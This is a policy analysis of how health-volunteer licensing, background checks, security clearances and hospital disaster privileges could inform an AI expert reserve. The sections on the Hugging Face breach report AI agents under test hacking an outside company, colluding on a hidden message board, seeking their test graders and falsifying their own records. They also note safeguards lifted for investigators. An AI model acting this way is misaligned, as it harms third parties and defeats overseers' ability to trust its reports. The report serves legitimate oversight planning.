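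Another section lets a state add private volunteers to its own emergency forces and send them through EMAC. States would then have a standing power to do this instead of relying on hurried orders, as they did in 2005. But Utah's experience suggests that a state should also say explicitly that these volunteers count as employees.

The act would probably have helped Northwest Medical Teams, whose members could have registered at home and started work through a host in the disaster area. MED-1 might have gained less, because it would still have needed a site and the act requires hosts to coordinate with the state to the extent they can.

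Adoption has been slow. The American College of Surgeons' *Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act* lists 18 states and the District of Columbia as adopters, with Maine and Washington the most recent in 2018. Lopez and colleagues also count the U.S. Virgin Islands, which would make 20 jurisdictions. Some legislatures changed the text. Indiana left out the liability and workers' compensation sections and relied on its older emergency law.

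California and New York have not adopted the act. CalMatters' *AB 1558* (2026) records that California's bill to adopt it passed the Assembly Health Committee 16 to 0 in April 2026, but the Appropriations Committee held it on May 14. New York's bill was in a Senate committee in the 2025–2026 session, according to Smith & Moses' *Enacts the uniform emergency volunteer health practitioners act*. Because the receiving state's law applies, the act could help the Fresno nurse work in Nevada but not a Nevada nurse work in Fresno.

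Illinois has gone further than the model. *Public Act 104-0306*, which took effect on January 1, 2026, allows a health professional with a valid license from another state to work in Illinois for the American Red Cross even without a declared emergency. This helps with disasters too small or too sudden for a declaration, such as an apartment fire.

### Standing compacts and pandemic waivers

About half the states belong to the EMS Compact, which covers ambulance workers and applies whether or not there is an emergency. An emergency medical technician or paramedic with an unrestricted license from one member state may work in another without applying for a second license when her duties take her there, for instance when she drives a patient across the state line.

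States can trust each other's licenses because they first agreed on common standards. Member states use the same national examination for new licenses, require fingerprint-based criminal record checks, and share licensing and disciplinary records through a common database. If a volunteer's home state restricts her license, she loses the right to work in the others. When a governor's declaration activates EMAC, its terms override the licensing compact's where they conflict.

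During COVID-19, by contrast, governors and state agencies waived parts of their own licensing laws in the spring of 2020 so that out-of-state health workers could start at once. New York, for example, let doctors and nurses licensed in good standing in any other state practice without a New York license. They did not have to be in a registry or be sent by their home states. Some other states required a short application or a temporary license.

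| Arrangement | Whom it covers | What starts it | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMAC Article V | People with a license from a member state, though its liability protection is for state officers and employees | A governor's declaration and the receiving state's request | Not required |
| Uniform act | Licensed health practitioners in a qualifying registry | An emergency declaration | Required, but can happen during the emergency |
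| EMS Compact | Emergency medical workers licensed by a member state | An assigned duty in another member state | No separate registration; states share records |
| COVID-19 waivers | Varied, often anyone with a good license from another state | An order by the receiving state | Often not required |

The waivers weaken any strong claim for advance registration, because a governor can give thousands of people legal authority with one order, without knowing their names. If licensing law is the only obstacle, a registry isn't needed to remove it.

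Even with a waiver order, someone still has to find the volunteers, and each hospital has to confirm that they hold the licenses they claim. Waivers also differ between states and expire, so volunteers have to find out what the current order allows. They have time to do that in a pandemic that lasts for months, but may not after a hurricane, as Northwest Medical Teams found.

A licensing waiver may also leave liability unresolved. Congress addressed part of this problem in the CARES Act, its main pandemic relief law, on March 27, 2020. According to Jackson & Campbell's *National Survey of COVID-19 Immunity Legislation*, the law protected volunteer health professionals from ordinary negligence claims during the federal public health emergency. A nurse on a paid contract would have needed other protection.

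The EMS Compact looks like the best of these arrangements for a short, sudden crisis, because people know beforehand what they are allowed to do. It is also the hardest to create, since legislatures have to pass the same text and agree on exams, criminal record checks and data sharing. A waiver takes a day, but it works best when the profession already has licenses that outsiders can check.

### Would one AI host accept another's vetting?

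An AI reservist generally doesn't need a license from any state to read an AI system's logs or test a model with its owner's consent. Her authority comes from whoever controls the system or the information, and they must decide whether to rely on someone else's vetting of her.

EMAC could still help in a few cases. Article I covers emergencies arising from a "technological hazard", which could include an AI system that disrupts a power grid. If one governor asked another for help, a researcher at a public university might count as a state employee and get EMAC's protection against lawsuits. An AI company could not request help itself, because only states can do so under the compact.

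The federal government already has something like license reciprocity for security clearances. A 2018 directive from the Director of National Intelligence generally requires agencies to accept one another's background investigations and clearance decisions. If Dr. Chen has a clearance through the Department of Energy, another agency should not normally start over. There are exceptions, for instance if her clearance is only temporary or if worrying information has come up since the decision. The new agency also decides whether she needs particular information and may check separately whether she is suitable for the job.

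AI companies don't appear to have a comparable public agreement. Suppose Chen passed one company's checks in March, when she tested a model for it, and a second company needs her in October after a model theft. The second company has reasons to hesitate. The first may have looked only for a criminal record, while the second is worried about ties to a foreign government. The second company may not be allowed to see the first company's file. And if the first company was careless, the second could lose its model.

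States take a smaller risk in recognizing one another's nurses than AI companies would in recognizing one another's reservists. The nurses have passed the same national licensing exam, the boards that license them are public bodies, and states don't compete with one another as AI companies do.

Under the uniform act, Nevada accepts a list of qualifying registries, so it doesn't have to judge every employer in California. AI companies could similarly agree to accept checks by one or two independent bodies, one of which could be a government agency. That seems more realistic than asking each company to trust all the others. But the Uniform Law Commission warned against extending its act to other professions without careful study, and the lack of a license for AI work is a good reason to heed that warning.

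A mutual-recognition agreement would have to settle at least these points:

- Which checks count: the members would need the same minimum for identity, competence and background, and a date after which each result is too old. "Vetted by Company A" would not be specific enough.
- What the host receives: a registry in the uniform act confirms only a person's identity and license status. An AI company would probably want to know what a check covered and when, even if it could not see the private file.
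- What recognition allows: it might cover reading logs on the host's own computers but not copying a model. Where two sets of limits apply, the stricter one could govern, as with the Illinois nurse.
- How bad news travels: if one member removes Chen for breaking its rules, the others need to hear quickly, and she needs a way to challenge a mistake.
- Who pays: the agreement could make the host responsible for a reservist's good-faith errors, as EMAC makes the requesting state responsible, and leave her liable for deliberate or reckless acts. It would also need to say who pays if the body that vetted her missed something obvious. Since a stolen model could be worth billions of dollars, a promise to cover the loss means little without insurance or a cap.
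- What starts and ends it: somebody has to decide that a crisis exists, request the help and say when recognition stops.

The last of these could be the hardest to agree on. A governor who declares an emergency after a hurricane is confirming what everyone can see, and the declaration may bring in federal money. A company that declares an AI emergency may alarm customers and investors and attract regulators, so it has reasons to wait. An agreement could let the company request reservists confidentially, with a short notice to a government agency. If the agency could also start the process, the agreement would have to say whether the company must respond within a fixed time, so that Chen isn't left waiting for an assignment as MED-1 was.

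## Trustworthiness: background checks and security clearances

Even if AI companies agreed to accept one another's vetting, somebody would still have to find out whether Dr. Chen can be trusted. The health systems are a less useful model for this than for licensing. They check volunteers' trustworthiness only lightly, mostly by looking for misconduct that someone has already caught.

### Background checks on health volunteers

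The license and federal exclusion list checks that are part of the Fresno nurse's Level 1 record could turn up misconduct such as stealing drugs or defrauding Medicare. Neither is a criminal records search. The nursing board may have run one when it licensed her, but that could have been 20 years ago, and her state doesn't have to run another.

Each Medical Reserve Corps (MRC) unit sets its own screening policy. The *MRC Deployment Readiness Guide* (2021), from the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO), recommends a national standard that each unit may modify. According to its checklist, all volunteers should undergo background checks "as resources allow", and unit leaders should ask their lawyers about standards and procedure.

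The guide sorts volunteers by training and experience into four tiers, which are separate from the ESAR-VHP credential levels. It recommends a background check for the top three tiers and warns that volunteers who deploy to other states through EMAC may need one. People in the bottom tier have registered but haven't finished joining the unit. They can still help in a local emergency after a short orientation, and NACCHO "highly" recommends, but doesn't require, a basic check for these last-minute recruits.

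So a unit that fingerprints everyone and a unit that can't afford to check anyone could both be following the guide. The Ohio respiratory therapist might belong to either, and a hospital would have to ask which checks had been done.

NACCHO is firmer about licenses. A unit should verify a volunteer's license again before activation or use the volunteer only for non-medical work. Putting licenses first seems reasonable for volunteers who mostly work near home and around other people, at vaccination clinics and shelters. Units should also have volunteers sign a loyalty oath or a code of conduct, though people with bad intentions would presumably sign it too.

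One item on the checklist would suit an AI reserve well. NACCHO suggests that units arrange in advance for the police or sheriff to run quick checks when volunteers have to leave at once. A unit with such an agreement doesn't need to check everyone early. An AI company could make a similar agreement with whoever does its background checks.

### The National Disaster Medical System

The National Disaster Medical System (NDMS) is stricter than the Medical Reserve Corps because it makes its responders federal employees. It is the health department's main source of disaster medical teams, and it also has teams that identify the dead and treat working animals. Most responders have other jobs, and the government employs them "intermittently", calling them up when it needs them. According to GAO, deployed responders have the same liability and workforce protections as full-time federal staff. This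 avoids the problem with private volunteers, whom EMAC may not cover.

The drawback is that the government has to hire and vet every responder. In December 2019 NDMS had 3,667 responders, 58 percent of its target of 6,290. It had already run short of responders during the 2017 hurricanes, when the health department relied on the Department of Defense and others for medical staff.

To speed up hiring, Congress gave the health department "direct-hire authority" for NDMS for most of 2018 and again from June 2019 to September 2021. This let the department skip steps such as rating and ranking candidates, but it did not speed up background checks. At the time of GAO's 2020 review, a separate office in the department did all the hiring for ASPR, which runs NDMS. GAO reported in a later audit that by January 2024 ASPR was building its own hiring office to improve the process.

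These audits show a system with too few people and a hiring process that both Congress and ASPR tried to fix. The enrollment gap doesn't show how much of the trouble came from vetting and how much from recruitment or paperwork. GAO also criticized the enrollment target because the department had not worked out which skills it needed or planned for several disasters at once. The true shortage could therefore be larger or smaller than 2,623 people.

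NDMS is still a useful precedent for AI. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), suggests a similar arrangement. An agency would hire or contract with AI experts before a crisis, put them through the clearance process, and keep them in "zero-hour" status while they kept their regular jobs. They could then start immediately when a crisis came. But Chen's vetting might take much longer than a nurse's, because her work could require a security clearance.

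### What a clearance involves

Chen can't apply for a clearance on her own. A federal agency has to sponsor her, or a contractor that does classified work. The process then has three stages:

1. Initiation: Chen fills in a long questionnaire about her life and gives her fingerprints. Mistakes here are costly. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the body that oversees federal vetting, puts the average delay from a rejected application at 12.5 days.
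2. Investigation: investigators check her answers against records. For a Top Secret clearance they may also interview her, her family, friends, neighbors and colleagues. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of this work for the government.
3. Adjudication: officials review the file and decide whether she is eligible.

Adjudicators follow guidelines from the Director of National Intelligence, which list 13 areas of concern, including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, debts, drug use, criminal conduct, outside activities and past handling of protected information. Many of these have nothing to do with whether Chen is a good engineer. Debts might tempt her to sell a secret. A brother who lives abroad could give a foreign government a way to pressure her, even if neither she nor her brother has done anything wrong.

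Vetting continues after someone gets a clearance. Agencies used to reinvestigate people every few years, but they have largely replaced this with "continuous vetting", in which automated searches of records alert security staff to new problems such as an arrest. The ESAR-VHP registries similarly recheck licenses every six months, though they look for much less.

An agency may also grant an interim clearance after a first look at the paperwork, while the full investigation continues. Experts told LawAI that this can save several months. But some agencies rarely grant interim clearances, and others restrict the people who hold them so heavily that they can't do much useful work.

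Interim access can also last longer than intended. In January 2025, President Trump authorized interim Top Secret access for up to six months so new officials could start work. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* cites a news report that one White House aide, who may have had such access, worked there for over a year without completing the normal process. She has since received a clearance. A reserve that used interim clearances would need them to expire automatically, because people would be too busy during an AI crisis to follow up on unfinished ones.

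### How long a clearance takes

The official figures for 2026 vary widely because they measure different things. The council groups Secret clearances with other "moderate risk" cases and Top Secret clearances with "high risk" ones.

| Measure | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work, April–June 2026 | 11 days | 24 days | Agencies that reported |
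| Whole process, January–March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days | Fastest 90 percent |
| Whole process for contractors' staff, April–June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days | All |
| Government's target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days | – |

ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reported the contractor figures from a DCSA presentation. These figures differ from the government-wide ones partly because a few very long investigations can raise the average a lot. Adjudication delays contractors more than investigation does. A Top Secret case took 20 days to start, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate.

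The process has become faster since early 2025, when the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took an average of 206 days, against a goal of 114 at the time. LawAI estimated in November 2025 that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that a Top Secret clearance with access to "sensitive compartmented information", a category of intelligence with extra controls, takes at least six months and often a year or more. Those estimates now look slightly pessimistic, but the official Top Secret figures may leave out some of the wait because the extra access needs its own review. GAO has also found that the government's data on clearance times are not reliable enough for proper oversight.

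The preliminary decisions are much faster, and they matter more than the long averages suggest. About 80 percent of people in the vetting process can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had supplied data recently, so the true share could be different. Preliminary decisions rest on partial evidence, such as a clean questionnaire, fingerprints and the most informative record searches. They allow someone to start a job, but not necessarily to read classified files.

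If Chen applied on the first day of a crisis, she might start work in three or four weeks but wait five to eight months for full access. A hospital could confirm the Fresno nurse's license online in minutes. Advance vetting would save far more time for AI reservists who need clearances than it does for nurses.

A sudden rush of applications would probably make the wait longer. DCSA's backlog rose from about 101,000 cases to 121,000 in the spring of 2026, partly because of higher demand. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help respond to a large AI-enabled cyberattack. In September, it had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Those people couldn't have helped much with classified work if an attack had come then.

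AI may eventually shorten the wait. In June, a DCSA official claimed that AI was taking background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). The official described software that makes many small decisions and then passes the result to a human. The claim may be true of particular steps, but the whole process still takes months on average.

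Clearing people early has its own costs. The government pays more than $5,000 for a new Top Secret clearance, according to LawAI, and a contractor's employee needs a new one if she hasn't had access to classified information for more than 24 months. A reserve that cleared 500 people and then gave them no access to classified information for three years could lose many of the clearances it had paid for.

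### Citizenship, drug use and stock

Some experts couldn't get a security clearance however early they applied, because they aren't U.S. citizens. LawAI points out that immigrants make up a large share of the top AI talent in the United States. A special authorization can give noncitizens limited access to classified information, but a crisis team could hardly depend on it. Medical licensing doesn't have this problem. Citizenship doesn't affect a nurse's ability to treat patients, and a Canadian nurse with a California license counts as a California nurse.

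A reserve could partly avoid this barrier by separating classified work from the rest. Much AI safety work involves a company's secrets but no government secrets, so a noncitizen could test an unreleased model if the company agreed, while a cleared colleague handled the classified intelligence. This would be harder when a task involves both kinds of secrets, as it might after a foreign government stole a model. A company may also worry about foreign influence itself, or face export rules that limit what it can show a foreign national.

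Past drug use is a less absolute barrier. Most states have legalized marijuana for at least some purposes, but federal standards are stricter. All agencies follow the same general guidelines, yet experts told LawAI that some show almost no tolerance for past use while others overlook it after several years. Agencies can sometimes make an exception for someone they badly need, but they do this case by case and it takes time. LawAI recommends shorter look-back periods or more exceptions for people who pose little risk. That seems sensible, since years-old marijuana use is probably weak evidence that someone will steal a model, though lying about it on the questionnaire would be more concerning.

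Stock is a different problem because it gives an honest person a reason to be biased. Many AI experts own shares or options in the companies they work for. If Chen owned stock in one AI company and advised the government on whether to shut down a competitor's system, her advice could make her richer. Federal conflict-of-interest rules might require her to sell, but few people would give up stock options for three weeks of public service. Restrictions that continue after she leaves government could also interfere with her career.

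LawAI describes several partial solutions:

- The agency could appoint Chen as a "special government employee", a category for temporary staff that makes some of the rules easier to meet.
- It could keep her away from information and decisions that affect her employer.
- It could grant her a waiver, after reviewing her particular case.
- It could hire her through a contractor, because contractors' staff are generally exempt from the rules for federal employees.

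Using a contractor is convenient, but the conflict remains even though the rule no longer applies. Chen would still own the stock and have the same reason to want the competitor's system shut down. Agencies have to watch for conflicts involving the contractor as an organization, but a reserve should still ask each expert what she owns and decide which jobs she can't take.

A long and intrusive process also puts off people who would pass it. The Performance Accountability Council says many qualified candidates have given up on government work rather than go through vetting. An AI reserve would be asking well-paid people to do the government a favor, so losing them this way could matter more than the number who fail.

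### The cost of a wrong decision

A license check mainly tests whether someone can do the work. An AI reserve also has to find out whether a reservist might leak, steal or serve another interest. Skill makes this problem worse, because an excellent reservist would know which files to take.

The distinction isn't perfect. Nurses have access to drugs, confidential records and helpless patients, and licensing boards discipline those who abuse it. But boards and criminal courts deal mostly with what people have already done. A person who plans to copy a model for a foreign government or a competitor may have no record of misconduct, and a spy would deliberately avoid getting one.

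Congress has started to treat AI companies' secrets somewhat like classified ones. A provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act calls for an "AI Security Playbook". According to ClearanceJobs, it covers insider threats, clearance decisions, counterintelligence and the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. ClearanceJobs benefits when more people need clearances, but the comparison is fair because the danger in both cases is that a trusted person will take something valuable.

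Mistakes also have different consequences in the two fields:

| | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Health volunteer | She could injure patients or steal drugs. The damage can be permanent, but it is usually limited to the people she meets, and colleagues may notice. | Another nurse on the list can usually take her place. |
| AI reservist | She could copy a model or pass on a weakness in its safeguards. Removing her afterwards wouldn't get it back. | In a narrow specialty there may be nobody else available. |

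The more harm a dishonest applicant could do, the surer the host must be that she is honest. Let *B* be the good an honest applicant would do, *H* the harm a dishonest one would do, and *p* the chance that a given applicant is dishonest. Admitting her makes sense if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *H*, which means *p* must be below *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm is nine times the good, *p* must be below 10 percent. If it is 9,999 times the good, *p* must be below 1 in 10,000.

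No background check can show that someone is that safe, so for the most dangerous kinds of access the host has to reduce *H*, for instance by supervising the reservist and making it impossible to copy the model.

The same formula is also a reason not to exclude people too readily. If an AI system is spreading through hospital computers and Chen is one of three people who understand how it works, *B* is very large, and a host would be making a serious mistake if it turned her away because of an old drug conviction. If the county excludes the Fresno nurse, it can call the next person, so a strict rule does little harm in her case.

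Checks for rare behavior also flag a lot of innocent people. Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 would steal a model, and a check catches 80 percent of thieves but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 50 honest people and still have a one-in-five chance of missing the thief. These numbers are invented, but any imperfect test for something so rare has this problem. A reserve should therefore let applicants explain a bad result, and it should not treat a clean one as proof that someone is trustworthy.

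The best compromise is probably to vet people according to the access they need. The Performance Accountability Council describes a tool that federal agencies already use to assess a position's duties and decide how much vetting it requires. An AI reserve could run a basic check on someone who will read edited logs on the host's premises, and save the full investigation for people who will work with model weights or classified intelligence. This would give it a larger pool for ordinary jobs and fewer people to investigate in depth.

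Even a clearance wouldn't rule out conflicts of interest. Chen could be loyal to the United States and still tell her employer what she learned about a competitor's next model. The host would have to ask separately about her employer, investments and job plans. California's new rules for AI auditors address similar conflicts.

### The registry as a target

Vetting files are valuable to the people vetting is meant to keep out. In 2015 the U.S. government discovered that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, its human resources agency, and stolen records from background investigations. The office said the theft affected 21.5 million people, including applicants' spouses and partners, and that the hackers also took about 5.6 million people's fingerprints. The questionnaires covered relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use, so a foreign intelligence service could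 have used the answers to decide whom to approach and how to pressure them.

After the breach, the president told the Department of Defense to build a new vetting system, which it planned to finish in 2019. EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up* quotes a GAO official who told Congress in February 2026 that DCSA now expected to finish development in 2027 or fiscal 2028. Since 2017, the government had spent about $2.4 billion on building the new system and keeping the old ones running, according to a congressman quoted in IANS's *US security clearances stuck in limbo*. GAO found that the latest schedule was better but still not reliable.

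An AI registry would be much smaller than California's list of 46,000 health volunteers, but each entry would be more useful to a spy. Someone who stole California's list would mostly learn where nurses work. A list of 300 AI reservists would identify many of the people who know how to investigate a stolen model or break a model's safeguards, along with their employers, specialties and phone numbers. If the registry also held their background files, the thief could see which of them had debts or relatives abroad.

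An attacker with the list could also send Chen a fake activation message asking her to log in somewhere. In a real crisis, she would be in a hurry and expecting such a message. Someone who could alter the registry might add a false person, change a grade, or replace Chen's phone number with their own. The host would then let in an impostor because the registry listed that person as safe.

The health registries suggest a partial solution. They record the result and date of each check, so a hospital can confirm that the nurse's license is valid without seeing everything in the board's files. An AI registry could record that Chen passed a check and when, and leave the interview notes with the investigators. Someone who stole the registry would still learn who the reservists are, but not the private weaknesses described in those notes.

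The registry could require two people to approve any change to a record. It could also confirm each activation by calling a number that the reservist and the host already had. The host should check the reservist's identity against a photograph or fingerprint on arrival.

These precautions would slow things down a little. Federal vetting reform is going partly in the opposite direction, since the government is combining its vetting records in one repository to make them easier to use and share. That should help an agency that needs Chen's file quickly, but it also gives attackers a single, very attractive target. For an AI reserve with a few hundred members, an extra phone call would take minutes, a short delay after months of vetting.

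## The host's permission: hospital privileges and access to AI systems

Even with a Level 1 record, a license that New York recognizes and a clean background check, the heart surgeon from Philadelphia still needs privileges from the Manhattan hospital. The hospital makes its own decision because it worries about liability and knows better than the people who run any registry what its patients need and what staff and equipment it has. Dr. Chen would likewise need an AI company's permission to access its systems.

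### Disaster privileges

Hospitals normally grant privileges after reviewing a doctor's training, past work and references. In 2002 the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, adopted a shortcut for disasters. Once a hospital has activated its emergency plan, its chief executive, the president of its medical staff or someone they designate may grant temporary privileges, according to Relias Media's *New privileging standard addresses emergencies*. The hospital doesn't have to use volunteers.

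Credentialing Resource Center's *Tip of the week* (2010) distinguishes "disaster privileges", which usually go to many practitioners during a widespread emergency, from "emergency privileges", which cover a specific patient's urgent need. But the Joint Commission's own guidance sometimes uses "emergency privileges" for disasters too.

Under the Joint Commission's *Emergency Management* guidance, the surgeon must show a valid government photo ID, such as a passport or driver's license. She also needs at least one other piece of evidence. What counts includes:

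- a current photo ID card from a health care organization that clearly states her profession
- a current license to practice
- primary-source verification of her license

Someone can also vouch for the volunteer. In JD Supra's account of an earlier edition of the standard, that person could be a practitioner with privileges at the hospital, or a staff member who personally knows that she can do the work.

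The hospital can therefore let the surgeon start before anyone has reached Pennsylvania's medical board. The Iroquois Healthcare Association's *Emergency Volunteer Management Planning Considerations and Resources for Hospitals* (2017) lists the steps in this order: register the volunteer, check her identification, process her request for disaster privileges, and begin primary-source verification.

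The Joint Commission requires the hospital to finish verifying the volunteer's license "as soon as the immediate situation is under control or within 72 hours" of her arrival, whichever comes first. According to JD Supra, a hospital that misses the deadline because of the emergency should document why.

Before it grants any of these privileges, the hospital needs a written staffing plan that covers identity checks, license verification and oversight of the volunteers' work. The *Joint Commission EM Summary* from the AFT, a union that represents nurses as well as teachers, describes the same requirements even for volunteers who come through staffing agencies, regional health care coalitions or federal disaster medical teams.

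The hospital's medical staff must oversee each volunteer practitioner, which takes time from doctors who already have too little. Timothy Seay, who directed emergency physicians in Houston, told Relias Media's *ED Accreditation Update* that quality oversight was the main extra burden the rules placed on heads of emergency departments.

The 2002 standard covered only practitioners who can work independently, such as physicians. Robert Wise of the Joint Commission said in Relias Media's *New standards coming for disaster volunteers* that this proved too narrow because a hospital can't keep running in a disaster without nurses. The commission later added rules for checking other volunteers and assigning them duties.

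Disaster privileges last as long as the hospital is operating under its emergency plan. The Joint Commission's *Emergency Management* guidance advises hospitals to review periodically whether they still have the right number of volunteers in the right specialties.

These rules let a volunteer start with limited trust, under supervision, while the hospital quickly completes the most important check. Colleagues can watch the surgeon work and stop her if the work seems beyond her ability. Confirming her license is a small task once the phones work. An impostor with a convincing forged license could still treat patients for up to three days, but a hospital can justify that risk if some patients would otherwise get no surgeon.

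An unregistered surgeon with a passport and a license could start work at a hospital as soon as a registered one. Registration still reduces the hospital's work over the next three days and makes an impostor less likely. A registry can complete the license check before the surgeon arrives, and the Credentialing Resource Center recommends using ESAR-VHP information to help issue disaster privileges.

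### Trusted access through OpenAI's Daybreak

AI companies also give some outsiders access that the public doesn't get. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity through its Daybreak program. The company's ordinary models refuse many requests that could help a hacker, but these refusals also obstruct defenders, who look for weaknesses by attacking their own systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from leading AI models.

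If Chen applied as an individual, she would have to be at least 18 and secure her account. OpenAI's checklist for individuals includes hardware security keys, which are physical devices for logging in. OpenAI would consider her identity and trustworthiness, the risks, what she plans to do, and whether she can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. For a large company, OpenAI may vet the organization instead of checking each user's identity. Users may work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

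OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers, Blue and Red. Red includes models that OpenAI trained specially to find and test security weaknesses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. With GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue users get the standard safeguards. Red users get fewer refusals, but only when they turn Daybreak on for a request, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*.

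The difference between the tiers can be very large. UC Today's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* gives results from OpenAI's own tests of advanced hacking tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model that OpenAI developed from GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95 percent of the requests, compared with 2 percent for Daybreak Blue and 1.5 percent for Sol. A reserve that recorded only "has Daybreak access" would therefore miss the most important fact, which is the tier each member can use.

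Red access could be very useful to Chen if a hospital asked her to investigate an attack on its computers. It wouldn't let her investigate OpenAI. She could send requests to a model and read the answers, but she wouldn't get a copy of the model, its training data or the company's internal logs. OpenAI could also cut off her access at any time. The main danger in trusted access is misuse of the model, while an outsider working inside the company might also steal it.

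### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt was on contract to METR from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. The three did much the same job that an AI reservist would do, though they did not belong to a reserve.

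In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about the software that would score their tests.

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and started work on its premises at 6:30 that evening. They don't say when OpenAI first approached them. The last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13, and OpenAI collected the message board data on July 20, nine days before the agreement. It is unclear how much of those nine days went to choosing investigators, checking them or negotiating.

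Once the two sides had agreed, METR got access within hours. OpenAI already knew METR, which had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and had published its approach to protecting confidential information in February. Wijk and colleagues don't describe any background checks. OpenAI may have relied on METR's reputation, much as Saint Vincents accepted the ophthalmologists because their own hospital vouched for them.

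**What they could see.** The investigators planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice. Their view of the incident changed as they received more data:

| Visit | Main data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 selected transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more; the full message board data arrived late on the last day | Too many gaps to draw confident conclusions |
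| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | A test suggested that most of the agents' relevant activity was missing |
| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had | Slightly over 90 percent of activity on the board, plus the discovery that agents had falsified parts of their records |

The transcripts included the agents' raw written reasoning. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they couldn't search OpenAI's computers themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

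Because the investigators had worked on the company's premises, they could no longer check some details when they wrote parts of the report elsewhere. For example, they could not check which agent had produced a particular line of reasoning.

They also depended on OpenAI for tools. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of usage for free. The model's safeguards against hacking got in the way until OpenAI turned them off for the team. A reservist who had arranged access without those safeguards in advance could have avoided this delay.

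The investigators were relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also run on, so they could not rule out that it had misled them. A competitor's model might have been safer in this respect, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's secrets to that company.

The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether they tried to hide their actions. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage or the company's plans to fix the problem. OpenAI chose the study period, which ended on July 13, although its agents kept compromising its own systems after that date.

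METR took no payment apart from the free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the report, except for a high-level account of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had over 100. The investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

The investigators acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their judgments about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their findings. A volunteer surgeon may also want the hospital to invite her back, but she isn't writing a public report about the hospital.

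The investigators spent six days on site and published on August 26, four weeks after the agreement. Drafting, company feedback and redactions took up much of the remaining time. The inquiry was narrow. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including how training produced the behavior, could take weeks or months. An AI reservist whose employer lends her for a weekend would probably not have time to finish either kind of investigation.

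### Evaluators who are already inside

A company could avoid some of these delays by having outsiders in place before an incident. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Amodei said these "embedded evaluators" should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

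The companies were more cautious in negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

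Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

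METR's six-person team also has to keep its work secret from other METR researchers who work with Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic withholds the models' design because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will consider sharing details for a strong enough reason.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less. It has three tiers of access:

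1. Evaluators do a narrow review and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report on these terms.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.
3. Evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as in the second tier. Only METR is at this level.

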